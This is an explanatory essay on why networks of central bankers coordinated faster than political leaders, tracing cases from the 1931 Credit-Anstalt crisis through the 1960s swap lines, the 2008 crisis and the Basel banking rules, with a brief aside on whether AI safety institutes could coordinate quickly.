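# Why technocratic networks coordinate faster than heads of government

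## What technocratic networks are, and how to time a joint decision

A technocratic network consists of officials from specialised agencies in several countries who deal with each other directly, without going through foreign ministries or heads of government. Central bankers run the best-known one. In the financial crisis of 2008, they moved well before their political leaders did. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. Three days later, six central banks announced joint measures to get US dollars to banks that needed them. The leaders of the G20, at that time nineteen large economies and the European Union, first met on 15 November, sixty-one days after the bankruptcy.

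Episodes like this one support the general claim that specialised officials coordinate across borders faster than presidents and prime ministers do. The claim predates Lehman's failure. In *The Real New World Order*, the legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter (1997) called networks of officials "fast, flexible, and effective". In *A New World Order* (2004), she listed speed first among the general virtues of such networks, but she took those virtues as given, so the claim about speed needs checking.

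The speed of these networks has four common explanations. The officials meet regularly and in private, so they know and trust each other. They share professional norms, meaning a common training and sense of what counts as a good reason. Each can legally act without asking anyone else. And they signed the necessary agreements before the crisis, so they only had to decide to use them.

It matters which of these explains the central bankers' speed, because some are much easier to copy than others. Governments have recently set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and study their risks, and have linked them in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (until December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes). Suppose one institute found strong signs that AI was rapidly automating AI research. Could the others join it in a response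 within days? A few years of regular meetings might be enough to make that possible, if meetings are what make central bankers fast. But if their speed comes from legal authority, meetings won't help the institutes much without new laws.

### Officials and leaders

*Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations* (Keohane and Nye, 1974) is the classic account of such networks. It describes transgovernmental relations, which are dealings between parts of different governments that cabinets and chief executives neither control nor closely guide. Political scientists had previously tended to assume that a state acts as a unit. In Keohane and Nye's account, these relations develop more easily when officials know their counterparts personally and when departments within each government want different things. For example, a treasury that is losing an argument with its own foreign ministry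 may find an ally in a neighboring country's treasury that is losing the same argument.

The word "closely" matters because these officials still work for their governments. A minister may know in outline what they are doing, but they don't need an instruction for each move.

Leader-level diplomacy is coordination that needs the agreement of presidents or prime ministers. Foreign ministries usually prepare it, and the leaders conclude it at a summit or on a call. It is the highest level of what Keohane and Nye called "interstate interactions", which the Forum of Federations' *The United States of America* explains as official exchanges between representatives of national governments. Some bodies fall between technocratic networks and leader-level diplomacy. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) in Basel, for example, brings together the G20 countries' central banks and regulators with their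 finance ministries, which are led by politicians who answer to a cabinet.

Slaughter sorted government networks by whether their members exchange information, help each other enforce the law, or bring national rules into line. None of these categories covers providing another country with billions of dollars within days. Her examples come mostly from routine regulatory work, and in 1997 she doubted that networks of judges and regulators would be much help against a serious economic or military threat. The central banks of 2008 look like an exception, probably partly because they had money to deploy, which most regulators do not.

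A central bank issues a country's currency and sets its short-term interest rates. It also acts as lender of last resort, which means it lends to solvent commercial banks that have run out of cash, so that they don't have to dump their assets and drag down other banks.

The governors of the 63 member central banks of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) meet privately in Basel every two months to discuss the world economy and the markets. These are known as the Basel meetings. The BIS also houses the Financial Stability Board's secretariat and several committees that write standards for banks and payment systems, but it has no power to impose those standards. According to the BIS's *The Basel Process*, agreements reached in Basel become binding only after each country approves them through its own legal process.

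The British AI Security Institute, one example of an AI safety institute, tests leading AI models before their public release, researches ways to make them safer, and briefs policymakers in Britain and in allied governments. It is now part of the Cabinet Office and has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks. On that description, while a central bank can create money immediately, an institute can only produce test results for somebody else to act on.

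### How a swap line works

The central banks' measures of September 2008 relied on swap lines. A swap line is an agreement between two central banks to exchange currencies and reverse the exchange later at a set rate. Swap lines are needed because banks outside the United States borrow and lend enormous sums in dollars. When their lenders panic, these banks need dollars at once. Their own central banks cannot create dollars, but they can get them through a swap line with the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which can.

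Suppose that the European Central Bank (ECB) needs dollars for a week, that one euro trades at $1.10, and that interest on the swap is 4.5% a year. The figures are invented, but the steps follow the Federal Reserve's *Central bank liquidity swaps*:

1. The ECB sells the Federal Reserve €1 billion at the market rate and receives $1.1 billion. The Federal Reserve credits the dollars to the ECB's account in New York, and the ECB credits the euros to the Federal Reserve's account with it.
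2. At the same time the two enter a binding agreement to undo the exchange in seven days at the same $1.10, whatever the market rate is by then.
3. The ECB lends the dollars to commercial banks in the euro area and takes collateral from them.
4. On the seventh day the ECB returns the $1.1 billion and gets its €1 billion back. It also pays interest of $962,500, which is $1.1 billion × 0.045 × 7/360.

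Real swaps last from one night to three months. Brookings' *What are Federal Reserve swap lines* explains that the interest rate is a fixed margin above the overnight index swap rate, a market measure of expected overnight interest rates.

If the euro falls to $1.05 during the week, the Federal Reserve's €1 billion would fetch only $1.05 billion in the market, but the ECB still owes the full $1.1 billion, so the Federal Reserve loses nothing. If a commercial bank fails while it owes the ECB $110 million, and its collateral sells for $90 million, the ECB loses the remaining $20 million. The Federal Reserve is not a party to that loan and still gets its money back. It is exposed only to the ECB, and it holds the euros until the ECB repays. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19*, a 2020 briefing for the US Congress, puts the credit risk to the Federal Reserve at essentially nil.

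Dividing the risk this way also saves time, because the Federal Reserve doesn't have to examine European banks. Examining them could easily take longer than the panic lasts. The economics blog Money and Banking, in *Central Bank Liquidity Swaps* (2025), notes that the foreign central bank already supervises its own banks and can better judge which of them are solvent.

Delegated authority is easy to confuse with legal independence. Delegated authority is a legal power to take a defined action without fresh approval from a minister, leader or parliament. The Federal Reserve has it for swap lines, which are decided on by the Federal Open Market Committee, the body that sets US interest rates. According to the Congressional Research Service, the new lines of 2020 rested on the Federal Reserve's ordinary powers, not its emergency ones. Legal independence is protection in law that stops a government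 from instructing an agency or dismissing its head over policy. An agency can have either without the other. A statistics office, for example, can be fully independent but have no power to lend money.

A standing arrangement is an agreement that the parties negotiate and sign in advance, so that in a crisis they only have to decide whether to use it. Since October 2013 the Federal Reserve has had standing swap lines with the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Canada, Japan and Switzerland.

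### Where the time goes

Response time is the time between a triggering event and the joint action taking effect. It has five parts, and each of the four explanations applies mainly to some of them.

| Part | It ends when | What should shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | an official who can do something knows about the problem | regular meetings, a little |
| Contact | the right counterparts abroad are discussing it | regular meetings |
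| Agreement | they have settled what to do and on what terms | trust from meetings, shared norms, standing arrangements |
| Authorisation | everyone whose approval the law requires has given it | delegated authority |
| Execution | the measure is in effect | standing arrangements |

The main argument for meetings is that they build trust. In *Bankers' Trust*, Sahasrabuddhe (2025) follows central bank rescues from the 1920s to the 2008 crisis. She argues that in a panic, when balance sheets become impossible to value, central bankers rely on what they know of each other. A governor calls a trusted colleague, and the two agree on terms before either involves their institution. She notes that loans from international organisations can take a long time to negotiate in situations where even hours matter.

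Shared norms should speed up agreement, since people with the same training already agree on basics such as what a bank run is. But critics also object to this similarity, and Slaughter reports that their most frequent charge is that networks consist of unelected technocrats who share an outlook and do not respond to the concerns of ordinary citizens. It is not clear how much a shared outlook explains the networks' speed. According to Sahasrabuddhe, some of the central bankers who received dollars after 2007 had no training as economists, and the group disagreed at first about what had caused the crisis and how to end it.

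Delegated authority reduces a different delay. Two governors who trust each other completely may still have to wait for a parliament. Agencies can avoid some of that wait by using memorandums of understanding, which Slaughter described as good-faith agreements negotiated and signed without the executive or the legislature. But a memorandum cannot give an agency a power that it lacks at home.

Standing arrangements let institutions negotiate terms before a crisis. They also make decisions easier to carry out, because the accounts already exist and the staff have practised. The Federal Reserve, for example, runs small test operations on its lines for borrowing foreign currencies, though it has never drawn on them outside these tests.

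Trust and standing arrangements are to some extent rival explanations for the networks' speed. If central bankers set prepared arrangements aside in a crisis and turn to their friends, as Sahasrabuddhe argues they have repeatedly done, then signed agreements matter less than they seem to. September 2008 doesn't settle the question. On a single day that month, the Federal Reserve (2008) announced larger swap lines for the ECB and the Swiss National Bank, which had held lines since December 2007, and new ones for Japan, Britain and Canada. So a central bank didn't need an existing line to get one quickly, though the famous three days began with a nine-month-old template, which must have helped.

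None of the four explanations gives much reason to expect faster detection. Central banks needed little help detecting trouble in 2008, because a bankruptcy filing is public and strain in dollar markets shows up in prices. A dangerous ability in an AI model can go unnoticed until somebody tests for it, so detection could well take the institutes longer than any other stage.

### Talking, announcing and acting

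People call a response fast if officials talk by phone at once, if they publish a statement at once, or if the measure takes effect at once. On 18 September 2008, the statement and the measure came at nearly the same time. The Federal Reserve published its announcement at 3 a.m. Washington time, and the Bank of England promised the first dollar loans to banks that same day, in a release reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Coordinated central bank action to improve US liquidity*. In banking regulation, the gap between announcement and effect is long, because a standard announced in Basel still has to go through each country's legal process.

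The time taken to agree a swap line should be measured to the moment when borrowing becomes possible, whether or not anyone borrows. The sums in the announcement were ceilings, and some lines have never been used much. For a summit, the equivalent is the moment when the first promised measure comes into force, which can be long after the leaders publish their statement. By that standard, the contrast between three days and sixty-one understates the leaders' delay, since 15 November was only the date of a meeting.

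### Why the comparison can mislead

The contrast is also unfair to leaders, because they get the harder questions. Hardly anybody loses from a swap line. The ECB gets dollars for its banks, the United States avoids a fire sale that would spill into its own markets, and the Federal Reserve takes almost no risk. But when a bank with branches in five countries fails, someone has to pay for it, and any euro one government saves must come from another. Central bankers have no authority to settle that, however well they know each other, so the decision goes to politicians.

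In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, Pierre-Hugues Verdier (2009) examined networks in securities regulation, banking and antitrust, all of which had a reputation for success. He concluded that such networks can solve fairly simple coordination problems when states want the same thing. They struggle when a policy shifts costs from one country to another, or when a country gains by breaking the common standard, because regulators face legal and political constraints at home and the network cannot monitor compliance or enforce its rules. In finance, Verdier (2013) noted that regulators' networks wrote detailed rules on bank capital, but that progress on insurance, hedge funds and credit rating agencies was negligible for a long time.

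A selection effect also complicates the comparison. Daniel Verdier (2012), in *The Choice between Formal and Informal governance in the areas of Currency and Trade*, argues that states choose between a treaty and an informal arrangement based on the type of problem, in particular whether it is purely cross-border or also has a domestic side. If he is right, networks and treaties have handled different problems from the start, and a difference in their average speed tells us little about the people involved. A fairer test would give the same officials an easy task and a hard one, or find cases where leaders faced a simple problem.

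Rescues that worked also leave better records than rescues that failed or never began. Slaughter conceded that nobody could systematically support her claims about the impact of networks, and that she could only generalise from clusters of examples. Sahasrabuddhe takes more care to cover failure. She devotes a chapter to the collapse of cooperation in the Great Depression, and she covers India and Iceland, whose requests for swap lines the Federal Reserve turned down. But her evidence on 2008 comes mainly from interviews with the people who ran the rescue, and she could not interview the leaders of Iceland's central bank. She leaves out the emerging-market crises of the 1980s and 1990s partly because central bankers had by then moved from letters to the telephone, which leaves little in the archives. She also acknowledges that nobody can measure trust in advance. She has to infer it from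 what the participants wrote at the time or told her afterwards, and people whose rescue worked have good reason to remember each other fondly.

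## 1930 to 1971: monthly meetings in Basel and the first swap lines

In 1931 Europe's central bankers could not stop a banking crisis that began in Vienna, even though they had friendships, a common doctrine and a new meeting place in Basel. In 1964 their successors raised $3 billion for Britain in about a day. Both groups had friendships and meetings, so something else must explain at least part of the difference.

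### The governors' circle of the 1920s

In the late 1920s most large economies were on the gold standard, meaning each promised to exchange its currency for gold at a fixed rate. A central bank running short of gold had to borrow, often from another central bank, or break the promise. Montagu Norman, who ran the Bank of England, and Benjamin Strong, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), arranged much of this lending. The New York Fed handles the Federal Reserve's dealings with foreign central banks.

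Their circle's best year was probably 1927. After a meeting on Long Island, the Federal Reserve agreed to cut its lending rate to take pressure off the pound, and the French and German central banks agreed to do nothing that might weaken it. Strong died the next year. Flores Zendejas and Nodari (2023), in *Central Bank Cooperation 1930-1932, A Reappraisal*, list the reasons historians give for the decline in cooperation that followed: Strong's successor, George Harrison, was more interested in domestic matters, the Bank of England and the Bank of France quarrelled over who should lead, and some central banks had to follow their governments.

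The BIS opened in Basel in May 1930. Part of its job was to handle Germany's First World War reparations, and its founders also wanted it to promote cooperation among central banks. They did not plan for it to lend in emergencies. Much of its money came from central banks, each of which decided how much to deposit. Sweden deposited about 28% of its foreign exchange reserves. The other creditor countries deposited 8% or less, and France deposited the smallest share.

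In January 1931 a Bank of England official, probably Harry Siepmann, wrote a memorandum about how a crisis might develop in a debtor country. One important bank might get into trouble, foreign lenders might pull out their money, and distrust might spread to other banks. He suggested that the country's central bank would then have to ask the BIS for help. But he and the BIS's general manager, Pierre Quesnay, both thought a great crisis unlikely, and nobody had turned the idea into an agreement when almost exactly this happened in Austria four months later.

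### Vienna, May and June 1931

On 11 May 1931 the public learned of losses at the Credit-Anstalt, Austria's largest bank, and of a plan by the government, the Austrian National Bank and the Rothschild family to rescue it. The plan frightened depositors, who withdrew their money and exchanged much of it for foreign currency. These exchanges drained the National Bank's reserves, so it needed foreign money too.

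| Date in 1931 | Days since 11 May | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May | 18 | The BIS arranges a credit of 100 million schillings, about $14 million |
| 5 June | 25 | Austria has used up the credit and asks for another |
| 13 June | 33 | The BIS asks all its member central banks to pay into an emergency fund |
| 14 June | 34 | The BIS arranges a second credit, with conditions |
| By 18 June | 38 | The Bank of England lends £4.5 million on its own |
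| 20 June | 40 | President Hoover proposes a one-year halt to payments between governments |
| 6 July | 56 | France accepts an amended version of Hoover's plan |

Global Financial Data's *The Collapse of the Creditanstalt Bank* gives the date of the first credit and attributes its delay to French objections. Austria spent the money within a week. The second credit depended on the Austrian government borrowing a further 150 million schillings abroad for two or three years, according to a historian's account reprinted by the blog Credit Writedowns (2009). France then demanded that Austria first give up its planned customs union with Germany, which the French saw as a step towards a political union that the peace treaties forbade. This dispute was unrelated to the bank's solvency, and central bankers could not settle it.

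The Bank of England then stepped in alone. *Austria Saved* (Nelson Evening Mail, 1931) credited the Bank's £4.5 million with averting a probable declaration of bankruptcy by Austria. At the exchange rates of the time, this was roughly the whole amount that the Austrian government had been told to find abroad. Norman had the money and didn't need any other central bank's consent, so he could move in days. But by early July he was telling Harrison that the Bank had lent as much in central Europe as it could, and in September Britain itself left the gold standard.

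The emergency fund, known as the Special Account, came closest to a general solution. Siepmann wanted the BIS to have money ready so it could lend immediately instead of collecting contributions for each rescue. The Federal Reserve supported the plan and had deposited about $9.7 million by the end of June. Norman would join only if "other powerful central banks" did. The Bank of France offered $2 million but wanted to approve every loan, which would have brought back the delay the fund was meant to remove. Belgium, the Netherlands and the Scandinavian countries declined.

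Flores Zendejas and Nodari blame much of this on governments. They have good evidence for some countries. The Bank of Italy's board submitted every decision to Mussolini, and the Bank of Lithuania would help only countries with which its government had normal political relations. The evidence is weaker for other countries, because some central banks were themselves unwilling to lend. The Dutch central bank first said that its statutes prevented it from joining. When the BIS insisted two months later, the bank cited economic difficulties instead, though its reserves were well above the legal minimum.

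Historians have been harsh about the BIS's performance. The economist Charles Kindleberger thought that the small size of the Austrian credit and the delay in granting it "together proved disastrous". Flores Zendejas and Nodari think this holds the BIS to a standard nobody had set for it, and they point out that newspapers at the time were full of praise. But the newspapers were not always well informed. On 5 June, the *Wall Street Journal* congratulated the BIS on having "satisfactorily cleaned up" the Austrian crisis, although the credit had run out by then.

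Austria's central bank may also have made the trouble harder to see, and personal ties between central bankers are not much use for spotting problems early if one of them is hiding something. Gil Aguado (2001), in *The Creditanstalt Crisis of 1931*, used Bank of England documents to show that the National Bank had secretly channelled funds to the Credit-Anstalt through British and American banks, as compensation for taking over another failed bank.

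### The Hoover moratorium

Heads of government did not do clearly worse than central bankers in 1931. On 20 June President Herbert Hoover proposed that governments suspend all payments to one another on war debts and reparations for a year. Germany alone was due to pay roughly $400 million in that time, nearly thirty times the BIS's first credit to Austria. France objected because it received the largest share of reparations, and it bargained with the Americans until 6 July.

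The leaders reached agreement sixteen days after Hoover's proposal, slightly faster than the eighteen days central bankers took to arrange their $14 million. Counted from 11 May, though, the leaders took fifty-six days, because Hoover made no offer for the first forty. His plan also needed the approval of Congress, which came only in December. The agreement was too late to save the German banks. On 13 July one of the largest failed to open, and the government soon closed the rest.

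The central bankers and the leaders had the same difficulty in that both needed France. The governors knew each other far better than the leaders did, but they still had no fund to draw on, no power to ignore a foreign ministry, and no terms already settled.

### What the 1960s added

After the Second World War, governments fixed their currencies to the dollar, and the United States promised foreign central banks gold at $35 an ounce. The new International Monetary Fund (IMF) lent to countries that struggled to hold their exchange rates. Most central banks had less freedom than in the 1920s, and many were in effect agents of their finance ministries, so one might expect them to have coordinated more slowly.

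At that time, central bankers met in Basel every month. These weekend meetings included informal discussions, a dinner for governors and many private conversations between pairs of central banks. Sahasrabuddhe quotes a description of these conversations as "an early warning system when things were beginning to go wrong". The Federal Reserve traditionally stayed away until 1960, when Charles Coombs, the vice-president who ran the New York Fed's foreign department, started attending and became a regular.

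The meetings soon proved useful. In March 1961 Germany raised the value of the mark, and speculators sold pounds to buy marks and Swiss francs. Over breakfast at the next Basel weekend, Max Iklé of the Swiss National Bank offered a three-month credit of $310 million to Roy Bridge, who managed the Bank of England's currency operations. Bridge refused, but his governor, Lord Cobbold, was keener and spent the rest of the weekend persuading other central banks to add to the Swiss offer. The package came to about a billion dollars.

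This is good evidence for the value of meetings, since the central bankers had no standing arrangement to use. Some of them were also willing to stretch their authority. Iklé later told Coombs that a swap between their two banks probably went beyond Swiss banking law, but that the Swiss National Bank's management would take responsibility for it. He also worried that the British government might block his dollars in London. Maurice Parsons of the Bank of England could not give him a formal guarantee but said that this was inconceivable unless the two countries were at war, and the deal went ahead.

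Coombs wanted an arrangement he would not have to improvise each time. In January 1962 he visited Julien-Pierre Koszul of the Bank of France at his apartment in Paris, and Koszul proposed a three-month swap of francs and dollars worth $50 million. The swap became the model for the Federal Reserve's swap network.

The network grew quickly. Coombs's *Treasury and Federal Reserve Foreign Exchange Operations* lists lines worth $700 million with seven foreign central banks and the BIS at the end of August 1962. By March 1963 there were ten central banks and $1.1 billion, and a larger British line brought the total to $1.55 billion that May. Coombs reported that central banks had drawn $978 million by the end of August 1963 and had already repaid $876 million of it.

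The borrower was often the United States. If the Dutch central bank, for example, had more dollars than it wanted, it could demand American gold for them. To avoid this, the Federal Reserve could act in four steps:

1. It drew Dutch guilders on its swap line, and credited the Dutch central bank with dollars in return.
2. It used the guilders to buy the unwanted dollars from the Dutch.
3. It waited for money to flow back out of the Netherlands, so that it could buy guilders in the market.
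4. It returned the guilders when the swap ended, at the original exchange rate.

The third step was the risky one, because the flow might not reverse in time. In September 1964, the Federal Reserve had drawn $95 million of its $100 million Dutch line, and Dutch dollar holdings were still only $5 million below their $200 million ceiling, according to its published minutes (Federal Reserve, 1964). Coombs had been discussing the problem with the Dutch by telephone.

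Negotiating early also gave the central bankers time to settle their disagreements. Members of the Federal Open Market Committee had little experience of international finance, and Coombs had to persuade them that the lines were worth having. In London, Bridge wrote that he did not yet trust Coombs, and he bargained a proposed line of up to $300 million down to $50 million. Iklé and Johannes Tüngeler of Germany's Bundesbank had to vouch for Coombs before the British were persuaded. These disputes took months, which did little harm in 1962 but would have been very damaging during a run on the pound.

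Sahasrabuddhe reads the British case as evidence for her theory that personal trust makes rescues possible. The case is awkward for that theory because the partner that began with the least trust became by far the biggest. In May 1963 the two sides raised the British swap line tenfold, to $500 million, and almost 57% of the Federal Reserve's swap contracts between 1962 and 1971 were with the Bank of England, according to an estimate in *Cooperation and the Fed Swap Network*. She can reply that the Bank's new governor, Lord Cromer, had good friends in Washington and New York. But Britain also needed dollars more than anyone else did, and the United States needed to prevent a devaluation of the pound, because speculators who forced one would probably attack the dollar next.

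Shared norms probably helped as well. In 1963 Coombs, Iklé, Tüngeler and an Italian colleague published *Conversations on International Finance*, after noticing how often they agreed. But Bridge had much the same professional background and still disagreed with them.

### The sterling rescue of November 1964

A Labour government took office in Britain in October 1964 and inherited a forecast deficit of £800 million in the country's payments with the rest of the world. Many holders of pounds expected a devaluation, a cut in the official rate of $2.80, and sold before it could happen.

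Britain was much better prepared than Austria had been. The Bank of England had already arranged $1 billion of three-month swap facilities, half with the New York Fed and half with Canada and six European countries (Newton, 2007, *The two sterling crises of 1964 and the decision not to devalue*). It could draw another $1 billion from the IMF at short notice. James Callaghan, the new chancellor (Britain's finance minister), had reached an understanding with the New York Fed's president, Alfred Hayes, in May, while still in opposition, that Hayes would support the pound if speculators attacked it.

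The pressure became intense on Friday 20 November. On Monday the Bank of England raised its interest rate from 5% to 7%, and Callaghan told parliament that the Bank was in close touch with other central banks. On Tuesday the selling resumed. Coombs heard that the Bank was losing $1 million a minute and had used up its swap line with the Federal Reserve.

Cromer had been pressing for spending cuts, and the prime minister, Harold Wilson, threatened to fight an election over the matter or let the pound float. Wilson told him to raise a large rescue package abroad if he wanted to prevent that. Lobster's *Historical Notes* treats these threats as the reason Cromer began his calls.

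Cromer telephoned his counterparts in the leading industrial economies. He was also in constant contact with Coombs and with William McChesney Martin, the chairman of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington. Coombs called on his own contacts at other central banks and won the Federal Reserve's agreement to a larger British line. By late afternoon on Wednesday 25 November they had $3 billion. The announcement came at about 2 p.m. in New York, which was 7 p.m. in London. (Sahasrabuddhe has the same hour but puts it a day earlier. The Bank of England's *Commentary* (1965) and the American announcement both support the 25th.)

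Eleven countries took part alongside the BIS: Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. The American statement, reprinted in the New York Fed's *The Money and Bond Markets In November*, gives only the American contribution. The Federal Reserve raised its line by $250 million to $750 million, and the Export-Import Bank lent another $250 million. If the whole $750 million counts towards the package, as the wording suggests, the United States provided a third of the total, and half of its share was an existing line. The administration had to agree to the Export-Import Bank's loan because the bank is a US government agency.

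It's harder to tell what the others could commit on their own authority. Callaghan told parliament that the $3 billion was "not a loan, but a series of facilities", and declined to give the terms. When some of the facilities were about to expire in February, the central banks replaced them with new ones that had to be repaid within three months, according to Hansard (1965), the official record of parliament. Most governors could probably grant a short credit to another central bank after a quick word with their finance ministry, or without consulting it at all. A loan of several years would have needed more than that, and Britain went to the IMF for one.

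The Bank of England's *Commentary* (1964) called the support "unprecedentedly swift". But "about a day" covers only the time from Cromer's round of calls to the announcement. Five days had passed since the selling became intense, and the central banks had been in touch since Monday at the latest. Even so, the response was a large improvement on 1931. The package was over two hundred times as large as the BIS's first credit to Austria, or about a hundred times after adjusting for US inflation.

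The US treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, cited the speed of the rescue as proof that international monetary arrangements were strong. A New Zealand newspaper, in *Devaluation Scare*, called that reading "derisory" and the system's performance disappointing. The newspaper had a point, since a sound system would not have needed a governor to raise $3 billion overnight.

### Why separate lines are quick

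The swap network consisted of separate agreements between the Federal Reserve and each of its partners. Bundesbank officials told Coombs that they did not want a third party in theirs. He thought they wanted to keep it bilateral partly for confidentiality and partly for speed.

Separate agreements save time compared with a pact that every member must approve. Suppose each central bank has a 0.9 probability of approving within a day, independently of the others. The probability that all *n* members of a pact approve within the day is then 0.9ⁿ, which is 53% for six members and 12% for twenty. With separate lines, the central lender can start with the banks that are ready, on average eighteen of the twenty, but no line can open until the lender itself is ready.

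All twenty members have only a 12% chance of approving the pact on the first day, but the average wait is only about two days if those who missed the first day have the same 0.9 chance on every later day. A single reluctant member, as France was in 1931, causes a much longer delay. If one of the twenty has a 0.05 chance of approving on any given day, the average wait rises to about twenty days, however quick the other nineteen are.

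Independence is also a strong assumption. A panic may push every central bank to approve at once, so that a pact does better than the formula predicts. Members may instead wait for each other. Norman made his support for the Special Account depend on other powerful central banks, and if they had all done the same, the probability of approval would have been close to zero.

The difference between the two designs showed in September 1965, when Britain needed help again. The meeting in Basel was bad-tempered. France withdrew and several others reduced their offers, which would have collapsed the arrangement if it had required unanimity. Instead, the Federal Reserve kept to its share and the remaining central banks contributed what they were willing to. The announcement gave few details about the participants or the amounts, but money still flowed back into London.

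### What the rescues could not do

These credits were all short-term, and none made British exports cheaper or reduced British imports. They gave the government time, in the hope that it would act. In July 1966 the Bank of England lost almost $1 billion more of its reserves.

By November 1967 the lenders were unwilling to continue. Cromer's successor, Leslie O'Brien, asked for $3 billion, and the European central banks told him to go to the IMF. The Federal Reserve (1967) recorded simultaneous talks in Washington and Basel over the weekend of 11 November. One proposal would have had central banks hold more pounds under a British guarantee against devaluation. In *Memorandum From Secretary of the Treasury Fowler to President Johnson*, the US treasury secretary asked to see the president about the problem on Monday. That Monday Wilson decided to devalue, and by the end of the week the pound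 was worth $2.40 instead of $2.80.

Sahasrabuddhe thinks Cromer's departure in 1966 made a difference. It may have, but he was still governor when France withdrew in 1965, and his friendships did not prevent it. A simpler explanation is that the central banks could lend quickly as long as they expected the pound to recover, and after three years of repeated crises they no longer expected it to.

Officials had worked out in advance how to limit the damage from a devaluation, and this still helped afterwards. The New York Fed (1968) described a series of joint announcements within the first week. But speculators turned to the dollar, as the Americans had feared. By 1971 the swap network covered fourteen central banks and the BIS and was worth $11.7 billion. On 15 August of that year, without the agreement of any other country, President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold.

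## 1974 onwards: why the same officials took years to agree on banking rules

The history of banking rules since 1974 is close to a fair test of how fast technocrats coordinate, because the central bank governors whose institutions arrange emergency credits also oversee the committee that writes international banking rules. The governors arranged $3 billion for Britain in about a day in 1964, but their successors took four years in the 1980s to agree on how much capital banks should have. The last part of their latest rules dates mostly from 2017, and the United States still has no final rule implementing it.

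### The failure of Herstatt

Bankhaus Herstatt, a small German bank, lost heavily by speculating on currencies. German authorities had repeated warnings about its dealings but did little before closing it in June 1974. They closed it in the late afternoon, after banks that had bought dollars from Herstatt that day had already paid for them in marks. The day was just starting in New York, and the dollars never arrived. The failure suspended the clearing of dollar payments there and exposed a lack of coordination among national supervisors, according to The Conversation's *Banking's future depends on learning lessons from the past*.

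Banks took almost 30 years to develop an institutional response to the risk that one side of a currency trade pays and the other doesn't (Schenk 2024, *Moving Money*).

The governors acted more quickly, deciding in September 1974 to set up a committee of supervisors, now called the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. It first met the following February, and before the end of 1975 it had issued the Concordat, a set of principles on which country should supervise a bank's foreign branches and subsidiaries. BIS's *History of the Basel Committee* describes the aim as ensuring that no bank escaped supervision. Eighteen months was a respectable time to get from a bank failure to common principles, but the Concordat divided up supervisory work, and no bank had to raise money because of it.

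### What a capital rule costs a bank

A bank's capital is roughly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Basel I, the Committee's agreement of 1988, set a minimum:

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets by multiplying the value of each asset by a weight that rises with its risk, then adding up the results. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in loans to companies (weight 100%), $40 billion in home mortgages (50%) and $30 billion in its own government's bonds (0%). Its risk-weighted assets are $120 billion, so it needs $9.6 billion of capital, or 8%. If it has only $7.2 billion, it must raise another $2.4 billion or cut its company lending by $30 billion.

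It could also hope for a generous definition of capital. Suppose the bank has issued $2.4 billion of subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after its other debts. If the rule counts this debt as capital, the bank already complies. If not, its shareholders face a large bill. Experts debating a definition in technical language can therefore be arguing over billions of dollars.

### Basel I

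The Latin American debt crisis of 1982 made supervisors doubt whether large international banks could survive their losses. In 1983 the US Congress, while debating a larger American contribution to the IMF, asked for a review of bank capital at home. It also wanted other countries to move towards the same requirements, because it feared American banks would otherwise lose business to foreign ones. Japanese banks, which traditionally had much less capital, were already large in the United States.

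*How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* (Amrein, 2024) follows the negotiations. In 1984 Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, suggested to the governors in Basel that banks hold capital of at least 5% of assets. They rejected the proposal. The Committee then started comparing the capital of large banks under several national definitions.

The capital target fell during the talks, from 10% in 1985 to 9% in 1987 and finally to 8%. By the Committee's calculations, French and Japanese banks fell short of the levels under discussion, and American and British banks could reach them only if subordinated debt counted as capital. Swiss banks were well capitalized and had been able to count hidden reserves since 1961. The final text allowed both subordinated debt and hidden reserves, but at least half of the required capital had to be core capital, meaning paid-up shares and disclosed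 reserves.

Charles Goodhart, who wrote a history of the Committee, thinks that 8% "emerged naturally" because most banks were already at 7–10%. Amrein calls the number a compromise. The two readings are similar, since negotiators who all have banks to protect tend to settle on a standard that most of those banks already meet.

The talks sped up because two members, the United States and Britain, negotiated outside the Committee. In January 1987 they announced their own agreement on measuring capital, and later that year they extended it to Japan. The other members now had to choose between joining a common standard and living with one they had not written. By December the Committee had a common framework, and the governors approved the final version in July 1988.

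Law was not the main obstacle to carrying out Basel I. In Britain, the Banking Act of 1987 required only "appropriate" capital and left the details to the Bank of England. The European Community adopted its version in 1989. Most of the remaining time was to let banks reach the minimum capital ratio of 8% by the end of 1992. In September 1993 the Committee confirmed that the G10 countries' international banks had met the minimum.

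### Basel II and Basel III

Basel II made the risk weights much more detailed and let large banks use their own models to estimate many risks. Basel III, which came after the 2008 financial crisis, required banks to hold more and better capital, and enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress.

| Agreement | Start | Text | National rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | 1984, Volcker's proposal | July 1988 | Banks had until the end of 1992 |
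| Basel II | June 1999, first proposal | June 2004 | European Union from 2007, US final rule in December 2007 |
| Basel III, first part | December 2009, first proposal | December 2010 | Most of it phased in from 2013 to 2019 |
| Basel III, final part | 2011, start of work on how banks calculate their requirements | December 2017, with market risk rules in January 2019 | Due in January 2023, still incomplete in December 2026 |

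The financial crisis had already begun by the time US regulators issued their final rule implementing Basel II. The BIS acknowledges in its own history that the need to strengthen Basel II was apparent even before Lehman failed.

The first part of Basel III is the exception, taking only a year from proposal to text. Political leaders probably helped the technocrats move faster. In September 2009 the G20 leaders called for new capital rules by the end of 2010, and in November 2010 they endorsed the result in Seoul, a month before the Committee published it. They also left the hardest arguments for later, including how far to restrict banks' use of their own models, which the Committee settled only in 2017.

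In March 2020 the governors set 1 January 2023 as the deadline for the final part. By the end of September 2025, almost three years later, the new credit risk rules were in force in around 80% of the Committee's 27 member jurisdictions and the market risk rules in nearly 40%, by BIS's count. In March 2026 the governors welcomed the progress and said about 75% of members had implemented the outstanding standards or would do so shortly (BIS, 2026).

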